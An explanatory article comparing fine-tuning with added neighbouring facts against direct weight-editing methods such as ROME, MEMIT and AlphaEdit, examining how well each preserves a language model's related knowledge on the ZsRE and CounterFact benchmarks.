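# Fine-tuning on neighbouring facts versus direct model editing: which better preserves related knowledge

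## Changing one fact in a language model and checking what else changes

Model editing, also known as knowledge editing, means changing particular facts a language model has learned without retraining it from scratch. A model learns facts from its training text, so some are wrong from the outset and others go out of date. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the United States elections of November 2022. Voters filled 435 congressional seats, 36 governorships and 35 Senate seats, several of which changed hands, so a model trained before then will name the wrong person for some of them. Retraining a large model to correct a few hundred names is prohibitively expensive. An edit has to add the new names while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge as it was.

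A fact in a language model can be changed by direct editing or by fine-tuning. Direct editing computes an update to selected weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) and adds it to them. ROME, MEMIT and PMET are the editors that appear most often in the comparisons. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a small set of chosen examples. Researchers long regarded it as the weaker method, because a model fine-tuned on new facts alone tends to get other facts wrong afterwards. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) disputed this in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned on the new facts, rewordings of them, and other facts that should stay the same, and reported overall scores that matched or beat those of the specialised editors. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, then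 restated the finding in terms of preservation, writing that fine-tuning that includes neighbouring knowledge protects that knowledge better than conventional editing does.

The first claim is about an overall score in which preservation is one of three components, while the second is about preservation alone. Whether evidence for the first also supports the second depends on which facts count as related to an edit and how the tests score them.

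### A fact and the facts around it

Researchers represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In an example from Gangadhar and Stratos, the subject is TextEdit (the text editor on Apple's Mac computers), the relation is "a product of", and the object is Apple. To elicit the fact, an experimenter writes the subject and relation as an unfinished sentence, called the prompt, and checks how the model completes it. Here the prompt is "TextEdit, a product of". The edit replaces the object, so the model should now continue with "Nintendo".

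A triple represents a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out in the mass-editing paper that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. Triples also leave out mathematical and procedural knowledge. They do, however, provide a fairly exact way to specify which other facts an edit puts at risk.

Neighbour facts are the most vulnerable to unintended changes. They share the edited fact's relation and old answer but have a different subject. If an edit changes the maker of TextEdit from Apple to another company, the model should still complete "Macintosh File System, a product of" with "Apple". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) expect neighbour facts to be vulnerable because their subjects lie close to the edited one in the model's internal representations, so an update aimed at one subject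 can easily change the others too.

Unrelated facts, such as the year in which an army commissioned a tank, should also stay the same, though there is less reason to expect an edit about TextEdit to disturb them. Facts that follow from the edited one should change. If Nintendo makes TextEdit, then the company behind TextEdit has its headquarters in Kyoto, not Cupertino. A model that still answers "Cupertino" has learned the new sentence but not its consequences, a failing of edited models that *PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) also notes. "Related knowledge" therefore includes both facts that an edit should leave alone and facts that it should change. The basic scores described below cover only the facts that should stay the same.

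### How a model gives an answer and how training changes it

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "TextEdit, a product of", an unedited model might give "Apple" a probability of 0.6 and "Nintendo" 0.001 (invented figures). In this setting, a model knows a fact if it gives the right object, here "Apple", a high probability after the prompt.

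The usual measure of how far a model is from the desired answer during training is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the desired answer is "Nintendo" and its probability is 0.001, the loss is about 6.9, and it falls to about 0.1 when the probability rises to 0.9. If the answer has several tokens, their losses are added together.

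Fine-tuning lowers this loss by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. Both prompts pass through the same weights, so the steps that make "Nintendo" more likely after the TextEdit prompt may also make it more likely after the Macintosh File System prompt. A loss computed on the TextEdit sentence alone does not penalise this side effect. Gangadhar and Stratos try to prevent it by adding facts that should stay the same.

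Much recent fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* because updating all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains an addition to it, *BA*, which is the product of two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank (the shared inner dimension of *B* and *A*) of 8, *B* and *A* together hold only 65,536. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins. After training, one can add *BA* to *W* and run the model without extra computation. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

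Training fewer parameters with LoRA does not safeguard other facts. LoRA restricts the form of the update, but the altered matrix still processes every prompt, including those unrelated to TextEdit. Gangadhar and Stratos use LoRA only for computational convenience.

### The two test datasets

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of facts, ZsRE and CounterFact.

ZsRE is named after zero-shot relation extraction, which means extracting a type of fact from text without having seen labelled examples of that type. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) built the dataset for that purpose, not for model editing, in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. They showed paid annotators sentences with the subject replaced by a placeholder and the answer underlined, and asked them to write questions that the underlined words would answer. For example, the relation "educated at"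 produced "Where did x graduate from?" and "What is x's alma mater?" After checking the questions, they had 1,192 templates for 120 relations, and filling these in with names gave more than 30 million examples.

Researchers who study model editing later adapted the questions. One item in their version is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", with 1958 as the required answer. The item also includes a rather clumsy rewording ("What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?") and an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, whose answer should remain 16 August 1975.

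ZsRE has two weaknesses as a test of editing. First, its statements are true, so the model may have learned them already. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model used in much of this literature, answers 26.4% of the edit questions correctly before any editing. Second, ZsRE tests preservation with an unrelated question drawn at random from a very large pool, but damage is most likely among neighbouring facts. Meng and colleagues therefore judged its locality score an insensitive measure of harm to the model.

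Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact. Each of its 21,919 records contains a deliberately false statement to teach the model. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings of the prompt, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten neighbour prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, among them the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society. Meng and colleagues found these neighbours by searching Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and object. The record also includes openings for free text, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by", to check what an edited model writes at greater length.

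Although the practical aim is to correct errors, the tests use false statements because a model's existing knowledge cannot include something untrue. If the model's output places Gazi University in Glasgow after the edit but not before, the edit must be responsible. Earlier benchmarks often asked for answers to which the model already assigned a high probability, which made editing look easier than it is. However, testing with falsehoods differs from ordinary use. Replacing a well-attested fact with an arbitrary one is arguably a different task from updating a model with the winner of last month's election, where the new fact fits with everything else that will be written about the subject.

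### Scoring an edit

Both datasets yield three percentages, which the table sets out.

| Measure | What it checks | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The edited prompt itself | The new answer is the most probable one | The new answer is more probable than the old one |
| Generalisation | Rewordings of that prompt | As for efficacy | As for efficacy |
| Locality | Prompts whose answers should stay | The correct answer to an unrelated question is the most probable one | For neighbour prompts, the old answer is more probable than the new one |

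In the TextEdit case, the edit is effective by CounterFact's standard if "Nintendo" has a higher probability than "Apple" after "TextEdit, a product of". It passes the locality test if "Apple" has a higher probability than "Nintendo" after "Macintosh File System, a product of". Baghel and colleagues call this comparison of two answers "success" and the requirement that the right answer come first "accuracy". Success is the easier standard, since a model that gives "Nintendo" 0.02, "Apple" 0.01 and "Microsoft" 0.5 passes CounterFact's efficacy test although it would most likely answer "Microsoft". Papers also score locality differently, so their figures are not always comparable.

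Locality scores should be compared with the unedited model's score, not with 100. Unedited GPT-J prefers the correct answer on 83.5% of CounterFact's neighbour prompts and correctly answers only 27.0% of ZsRE's unrelated questions. An editor that left every other fact unchanged would get these same scores.

The edit score combines the three percentages in a harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

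edit score = 3 / (1/efficacy + 1/generalisation + 1/locality)

A small percentage has a large reciprocal, so one poor result pulls the harmonic mean down. On CounterFact, for example, unedited GPT-J scores 15.2 for efficacy, 17.7 for generalisation and 83.5 for locality. (Efficacy is above zero because the model is sometimes wrong about the real fact and prefers the false answer.) The reciprocals are 0.0658, 0.0565 and 0.0120, which add up to 0.1343, and 3 divided by 0.1343 is 22.3. The published score is 22.4, and rounding in the three percentages explains the difference. An ordinary average would be much higher, at 38.8. Even perfect locality would raise the harmonic mean only to 22.7.

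Real editors have come close to both extremes. MEND, in which an auxiliary network predicts the change to the weights, scored 23.1 when Meng and colleagues used it to make 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J at once. Its locality was high, at 83.0, only because it had left the model almost unchanged. In the experiments that introduced CounterFact, also by Meng and colleagues, plain fine-tuning on one fact at a time failed in the opposite way. Efficacy was 100 and generalisation 96.6, but locality fell to 10.3 because the model also gave the new answer for nearly every neighbour, and the edit score was 25.5.

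The harmonic mean makes failures of this size clear, but it is less useful when two methods both work reasonably well, because a gain in one component can offset a loss in another. Suppose one editor scores 99 for efficacy, 80 for generalisation and 75 for locality, and a second scores 99, 95 and 70. The second has the higher edit score, 85.9 against 83.5, but it has disturbed more neighbour facts. Any claim that one method preserves related knowledge better than another therefore has to rest on the locality scores.

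## The case for editing the weights directly

Advocates of direct editing hold that a model recalls a given fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, in an identifiable part of the network, so a small change there should alter that fact and disturb little else. Fine-tuning has no such target, and researchers had already seen it damage many other facts by the time ROME appeared in 2022.

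### Early experiments with fine-tuning

In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) worked with BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. They first trained it on about 34,000 facts until it answered 50.5% of the test questions correctly. Then they changed 32 of the facts and fine-tuned a single layer on only those. Accuracy on the changed facts reached about 80%, but accuracy on the unchanged ones fell to 0.4% when they trained the first layer, 15.1% when they trained a middle layer and 1.1% when they trained the last.

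Limiting how far each weight could move helped a great deal. When Zhu and colleagues kept every weight within a small distance δ of its original value, the model answered 77.8% of the changed facts and 43.4% of the unchanged ones correctly. They also tried mixing facts that should stay the same into the training, as Gangadhar and Stratos later recommended. In preliminary runs without the limit, the model still forgot. With the limit, mixing raised accuracy on unchanged facts to 46.5% but lowered it on changed facts to 74.3%, and with 512 facts to change it made retention worse in two of the three layers they tried.

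De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, changed one answer at a time in a question-answering model trained on ZsRE. Fine-tuning all the layers made every edit, but the model kept only 67.6% of its other answers. When they fine-tuned only the first layer, the model kept 91.4%. Their own editor, a hypernetwork that predicts the weight change as MEND does, made 94.7% of the edits, and the model kept 98.7% of its other answers.

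De Cao and colleagues had trained this hypernetwork to leave the model's other predictions unchanged. When they trained it to keep the weight change small instead, retention fell to 46.7%. A small change to the weights can therefore do a great deal of harm if it points in the wrong direction, so advocates of direct editing can't rely on the size of the change alone. ROME also accounts for direction, using statistics on what else passes through the weights it alters.

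The low opinion of fine-tuning lasted into 2023, when the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* listed weak locality as a drawback of fine-tuning with such limits.

### Tracing a fact through the network

Transformers, the type of network behind all these models, turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revise that vector layer by layer. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector.

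Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing to find out which of these steps matter for a fact. They first run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every intermediate vector. Next, they run the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which obscures the subject and makes the correct answer, "Seattle", unlikely. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore one of the recorded vectors, at a chosen token and layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information the answer depended on.

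Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% in the noisy one. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points of that loss. To compare feed-forward and attention blocks, they restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers of one kind at a time. At the same token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

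### How ROME writes a new fact

Each feed-forward block contains two weight matrices. The first expands the token's vector, and the second, *W*, maps the result back to the original size. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats *W* as a store of keys and values. The vector *k* that enters *W* is the key and represents the subject. The output *Wk* is the value and holds the information retrieved about that subject.

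Suppose the edit changes TextEdit's maker to Nintendo. ROME first computes TextEdit's key, *k*₁, by running the model on the name "TextEdit" preceded by various short random texts and averaging the vectors that enter *W* at the name's last token.

It then uses gradient descent to find a new value, *v*₁, adjusting only the output vector and keeping all the weights frozen. The search continues until replacing *W*'s usual output with *v*₁ makes "Nintendo" probable after "TextEdit, a product of". A second term in the search penalises any change in how the model continues "TextEdit is a". Without it, the edit could easily change what sort of thing the model takes TextEdit to be, because the key depends only on the subject and the words before it. The model therefore retrieves the new value whatever follows "TextEdit" in the prompt, not only when the next words are "a product of".

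The last step changes *W* so that *k*₁ produces *v*₁ exactly, while the outputs for all other stored keys change as little as possible in total squared error. This problem has an exact solution:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁)(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁)

The term *v*₁ − *Wk*₁ is the change needed in TextEdit's output. The covariance term *C* is proportional to the average of *kk*ᵀ over the keys that ordinary text produces. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia. *C* measures how heavily text uses each direction in the space of keys, and multiplying by its inverse steers the update away from the heavily used directions. The whole addition is one column multiplied by one row, so it is a matrix of rank one.

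The formula also gives the side effect on any other subject. If that subject has key *k*, its output changes by

(*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) × (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁)

The fraction is the share of TextEdit's change that the other subject receives.

### A two-dimensional example

Consider an example in which keys have two components and *C* is the identity matrix, so text uses all directions equally. If TextEdit's key is (1, 0), the share of the change that another subject receives is the first component of its key. The Panzer 58 tank, with key (0, 1), receives nothing. The Macintosh File System, with key (0.6, 0.8), receives 0.6 of the change, so its output moves more than halfway towards whatever makes the model answer "Nintendo". "Apple" may remain the top answer for the file system if it was far enough ahead before the edit, but otherwise the edit has spilled over.

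The example shows why ROME's edits should be local and how they can fail to be. Real keys have thousands of components, so unrelated subjects can have keys almost at right angles to each other. Editing one subject then hardly affects the rest. Neighbouring facts are the exception because their subjects tend to have similar keys.

The covariance term can reduce the damage. Suppose text often produces keys in the direction of the Macintosh File System, so that *C* is the identity plus 9*k*₂*k*₂ᵀ, where *k*₂ is (0.6, 0.8). The share that reaches this neighbour falls from 0.6 to 0.09. But the tank, which was unaffected before, now receives −0.64 of the change, because two dimensions leave no other direction to absorb the update. A real layer has many more little-used directions. Even so, *C* protects keys that are common in Wikipedia, and a neighbour with an unusual key benefits much less. Baghel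 and colleagues later tried adding neighbour facts to the update.

### ROME against fine-tuning, one edit at a time

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with two kinds of fine-tuning on CounterFact, restoring the original model after each edit. They used 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. One of the two kinds of fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move, as Zhu and colleagues had done.

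| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Limited fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | Limited fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
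| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on both rewordings and neighbouring facts, and it did much better than plain fine-tuning. On locality alone, however, limited fine-tuning did just as well on GPT-J, where the gap of 0.3 is well within the margin of error, and came within about five points on GPT-2 XL. But limited fine-tuning generalised poorly, as the model learned the edited sentence and often gave the old answer when the wording changed.

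Both fine-tuning baselines were also fairly simple. Meng and colleagues trained one layer on the edited statement, without rewordings or other facts the model was meant to keep, and stopped once the new answer had a probability of about 97%. They did try several settings on 50 records to choose the layer and the limit on weight changes, though. Later critics argue that researchers in this field had run fine-tuning badly.

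Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and models edited with limited fine-tuning, across 50 facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

The sample texts show a kind of damage that CounterFact's locality score misses. After an edit making Microsoft the developer of Sonic Drift 2, a Sega video game, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". Meng and colleagues call this essence drift and saw it more often after plain fine-tuning. The neighbour prompts all concern other subjects, so an edit can distort the model's other knowledge about the edited subject without lowering the locality score.

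### Does an edit have to be where the fact is?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that they had found where facts are stored. When they applied it at each layer of GPT-2 XL in turn, generalisation peaked at layer 18, within the range they had identified by causal tracing.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, objected that this agreement holds only for averages. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. They also tested whether editing a fact at a given layer works better when tracing places the fact there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of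 the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%.

Those percentages should be interpreted cautiously, because ROME made the new answer highly probable at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They also made the task more like causal tracing by editing the model to give the true answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing then had some predictive value, but choosing an early or middle layer without using the trace still worked better.

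A defender of direct editing can accept all this and keep the method. ROME's algebra requires only that the chosen layer's output at the subject's name influence the answer, and for most facts early and middle layers meet that condition wherever tracing places the fact. But the defender must give up the original reason for expecting little disturbance, because if an edit can succeed in a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored, its precision cannot come from having located the fact. The argument that editing preserves related knowledge then depends on the covariance term and on how far apart the keys are.

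### Thousands of edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time, and repeating it soon causes trouble. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that it performed well up to 10 edits and deteriorated from 32 onwards. They designed MEMIT to make many edits together. It collects the keys of all the edited subjects as the columns of a matrix *K*₁ and the changes their outputs need as the columns of *R*, and computes

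Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here *C*₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. ROME requires the edited key to produce the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new keys, with λ setting how much the old ones count. In the two-dimensional example, with *C*₀ equal to the identity, TextEdit receives 0.5 of the intended change and the Macintosh File System receives 0.3. Reducing *C*₀ to a tenth of that raises these figures to 0.91 and 0.55, so the stronger edit also spills over more.

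MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), so that no single matrix has to change very much. It first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to make up one sixth of the difference from the current vector, recalculates the difference, edits layer 4 to make up one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes up the rest.

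With 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for generalisation and 73.7 for locality. The unedited model scored 83.5 for locality. Fine-tuning with weight decay, which pulls weights towards smaller values to limit forgetting, scored 99.4, 77.0 and 46.9 on the same three tests. It also left the model unable to write normal text. A measure of variety in its output, which falls when a model repeats itself, dropped from 622 to 294. ROME scored about 50 on all three tests, no better than chance.

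The 27-point gap in locality is strong evidence for direct editing over fine-tuning on the new facts alone, but the gap varies across relations. On facts about which company owns a product, which are similar to the TextEdit example, MEMIT had to trade generalisation against locality. MEMIT also took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 edits, while fine-tuning took about 29 minutes.

### Forgetting after repeated edits

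A model in use would need new edits as facts changed, not one large batch. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by editing GPT-J repeatedly, using 2,000 CounterFact facts for MEMIT. With both ROME and MEMIT, the score on neighbour facts declined steadily as edits accumulated, and a single further edit could then disable the model. With MEMIT, the gradual decline lasted much longer and sudden failure was less likely, but some edits did not take hold, whereas ROME's edits all succeeded until the collapse.

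Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, traced the problem to the compromise in MEMIT's formula, where protecting old keys competes with fitting new ones. They removed the competition by restricting the update to directions that the old keys do not use. If *K*₀ holds the keys to preserve, the update is multiplied by a projection matrix *P*, chosen so that Δ*PK*₀ = 0. The edited matrix then gives the same output as before for every key in *K*₀:

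(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

In the two-dimensional example, an edit that preserves the Macintosh File System's key (0.6, 0.8) can only use the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). An update in that direction can make the full change to TextEdit without affecting the Macintosh File System, but it has to be 1.25 times as large as ROME's. If the tank's key (0, 1) must also be preserved, the two preserved keys span both dimensions, so no edit is possible.

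Fang and colleagues build *K*₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and look for directions in which *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ has an eigenvalue of zero, meaning that none of those keys has a component in them. Exact zeros are rare in real layers, so they count any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only keys that resemble the sample. Another term in AlphaEdit's objective protects the facts changed in earlier rounds.

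Researchers compared the editing methods after 2,000 edits, made in successive batches of 100, on GPT-J and on Llama 3, a newer model with eight billion parameters.

| Method | Llama 3 efficacy | Llama 3 generalisation | Llama 3 locality | GPT-J efficacy | GPT-J generalisation | GPT-J locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 | 92.2 | 72.4 | 43.4 |
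| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit is a clear improvement on ROME and MEMIT. It kept general ability intact on six language tasks up to 3,000 edits, whereas scores with the other editors had fallen close to zero by 2,000. Yet it still lowers Llama 3's locality by 21.6 points compared with the unedited model. Projection protects the sampled keys much better than it protects the neighbours. The older editors do so badly on Llama 3 that plain fine-tuning has a higher edit score than MEMIT, 62.2 against 59.9, though both methods badly damage the model.

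Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced the reported efficacy, generalisation and locality after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored close to 50 on all three CounterFact measures. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J's efficacy was back at 97.8 and its locality was 62.2. Suresh and Hariharan could not explain this recovery, which may point to a fault in the evaluation. Llama 3's loss of general ability is harder to dismiss. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

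AlphaEdit's results also depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-3B, efficacy reached 99.8 and locality fell only from 84.0 to 80.0, the best preservation in the study. On Gemma-2, efficacy was 45.3 and locality fell from 86.1 to 55.2. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a step in Gemma-2 that rescales the output of each feed-forward block, so that a change to *W* no longer adds to the token's vector in the way the algebra assumes. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but the unedited model already scored near 50 on the locality test, so the problem may be in the testing.

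Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce AlphaEdit's results for written text. Fang and colleagues had reported that edited models wrote almost as fluently as before. Suresh and Hariharan replaced a faulty text-generation routine, which restored normal output from the unedited models, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. They could not determine whether the remaining fault lay in the released code or in the edits.

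## The case for fine-tuning on the new fact together with other facts

AlphaEdit's poor results on Gemma-2 illustrate a general drawback of direct editing: its algebra depends on how the network is built. ROME requires knowing which words name the subject, which layer to change, and the covariance of ordinary keys in that layer. MEMIT requires the same information for several layers. Fine-tuning requires none of it and works on any trainable model. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) aimed to keep that simplicity in *Model Editing by Pure Fine-Tuning*, the preprint of *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*. They left the training procedure alone and changed which words count towards the loss and which facts the model trains on.

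### The training objective

Plain fine-tuning on a set of edits, *E*, minimises the loss on each whole sentence *x*:

−Σ log *p*(*x*), summed over every *x* in *E*

For "TextEdit, a product of Nintendo", this total includes a loss for "product" and "of" as well as for "Nintendo". Part of the training therefore goes into making the wording of the prompt more likely, which has nothing to do with the edit. Gangadhar and Stratos minimise this instead:

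−Σ log *p*(*o* | *π*), summed over every (*π*, *o*) in *E* ∪ *P* ∪ *R*

Here *π* is a prompt, *o* is its answer, and *p*(*o* | *π*) is the probability of the answer given the prompt. Only the answer tokens contribute to the loss. This is called prompt masking, and it was expected to focus training on the new answers and reduce the damage to other facts.

The set *P* is meant to improve generalisation. For each edit, Gangadhar and Stratos have the unedited model generate short texts and put them in front of the prompt. The prompt and answer stay the same, so these are not really rewordings, and some are very odd. *Better Call SAUL* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reuses the method and lists some of these openings, such as "The present invention relates." and "Q: Why is my code not." In one example, "Q: How can I use a." comes before a statement that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is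 English. ROME uses random openings for much the same reason.

The set *R* contains facts that the edits should not alter. Gangadhar and Stratos draw them at random from the training part of the dataset and leave out any fact that appears in the tests. A model therefore can't get a high locality score just by memorising the test answers. The protection has to carry over from the facts in *R* to facts that were not in the training data.

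Suppose, for example, that *R* contains "iPhone 11, a product of" with the answer "Apple", to which the unedited model gives a probability of 0.6 (all probabilities here are invented). After the TextEdit prompt, the model gives "Nintendo" a probability of 0.001. The two losses are 0.5 and 6.9, or 7.4 in total. Now suppose that training raises "Nintendo" to 0.9 for TextEdit but also lowers "Apple" to 0.05 for the iPhone. The total loss is then 3.1, of which only 0.1 comes from the TextEdit sentence. Training on the edit alone would therefore have almost no loss left to reduce. When the iPhone fact is included, it accounts for nearly all the remaining loss, so the next steps of gradient descent raise the probability of "Apple" for the iPhone again.

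The loss on *R* trains the model towards the answers in the dataset, whether or not it gave those answers before. Training keeps raising the probability of "Apple" after it returns to 0.6, because any higher probability lowers the loss further. If the unedited model had given the wrong answer for the iPhone, training would teach it the right one.

### Ten thousand edits at once

The main experiment repeats MEMIT's large test, with 10,000 edits to GPT-J from each dataset. For every edit, Gangadhar and Stratos generated 15 rewordings and drew 20 random facts. Adding these 150,000 rewordings and 200,000 random facts to the 10,000 edits gives 360,000 training examples. Every example has the same weight in the training loss, so more than half of the total weight is on facts that should stay unchanged.

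They added the parts of the method one at a time. The table gives their results on CounterFact, with fluency (how varied the model's writing is) in the last column.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Edit score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 |
| Fine-tuning on whole sentences | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 | 626.1 |
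| Fine-tuning on answers only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 | 563.6 |
| Answers only, with rewordings | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 | 550.7 |
| Answers only, with rewordings and random facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 352.0 |

Prompt masking made the edits much more effective but did not protect neighbour facts on this dataset, where locality fell by about two points. Adding the rewordings raised generalisation from 62.1 to 92.5, even though they are odd and the test uses genuine ones. Adding random facts then raised locality from 38.0 to 72.0 and lowered efficacy by 1.2 points. No other change in the table affected locality as much.

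Gangadhar and Stratos also tried adding direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one given answer to another. They used it to make the model prefer the new answer to the old one, which is what CounterFact's efficacy test checks. Adding DPO brought no benefit, and locality dropped to 70.1.

Random facts can protect neighbours partly because, at this scale, some of them are likely to be related to the edited fact. All 360,000 examples belong to one training run, so the TextEdit edit is trained alongside all the added facts, not just its own 20. A pool of 200,000 facts from the same dataset probably contains many about other companies' products, and some about Apple's. Every CounterFact edit also replaces a true answer with a false one of the same kind, so a model trained only on these edits can lower its loss by moving away from true answers in general. With the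 added facts in training, moving away from true answers would raise the loss on those facts.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment and, unlike Gangadhar and Stratos, tested the random facts without the rewordings. They fine-tuned all the layers of GPT-J rather than using LoRA. In the first four rows below, they trained only on the answer tokens. The last row is their own method, SAUL, which adds a random fact after each edit and trains on both the answer and that fact.

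| Training data | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact locality | CounterFact fluency | ZsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits only | 91.2 | 36.9 | 452.1 | 32.7 |
| Edits and random facts | 87.6 | 73.5 | 379.0 | 32.2 |
| Edits and rewordings | 99.2 | 44.7 | 190.9 | 37.8 |
| Edits, rewordings and random facts | 95.1 | 71.8 | 208.7 | 40.1 |
| Each edit joined to a random fact | 92.8 | 74.6 | 600.7 | 37.8 |

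On CounterFact, adding only random facts to the training data doubled locality from 36.9 to 73.5, level with MEMIT. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that the gain holds under a different training method and does not depend on the rewordings. But they used the random facts that Gangadhar and Stratos had released, so their experiment does not show how much the choice of facts matters.

The edit scores are so close that their components matter more. Neighbour-augmented fine-tuning scored 86.5 to MEMIT's 85.8 because it generalised better, by five points. If its generalisation had only equalled MEMIT's, its edit score would have been 85.0, below MEMIT's. On locality, it was 1.7 points behind MEMIT, a small gap but larger than the margins of error, and slightly ahead of PMET, which scored 71.4. The experiment supports Gangadhar and Stratos's claim that fine-tuning can match or exceed specialised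 editors in edit score, but the methods nearly tied on preserving neighbouring facts.

### Locality scores higher than the unedited model's

The lead looks much larger on ZsRE, where neighbour-augmented fine-tuning had an edit score of 62.0 and a locality score of 35.6, compared with 50.7 and 26.6 for MEMIT. But the unedited model's locality score is 27.0, so the 8.6 points gained by fine-tuning reflect more correct answers to unrelated questions after the edits than before, rather than preservation.

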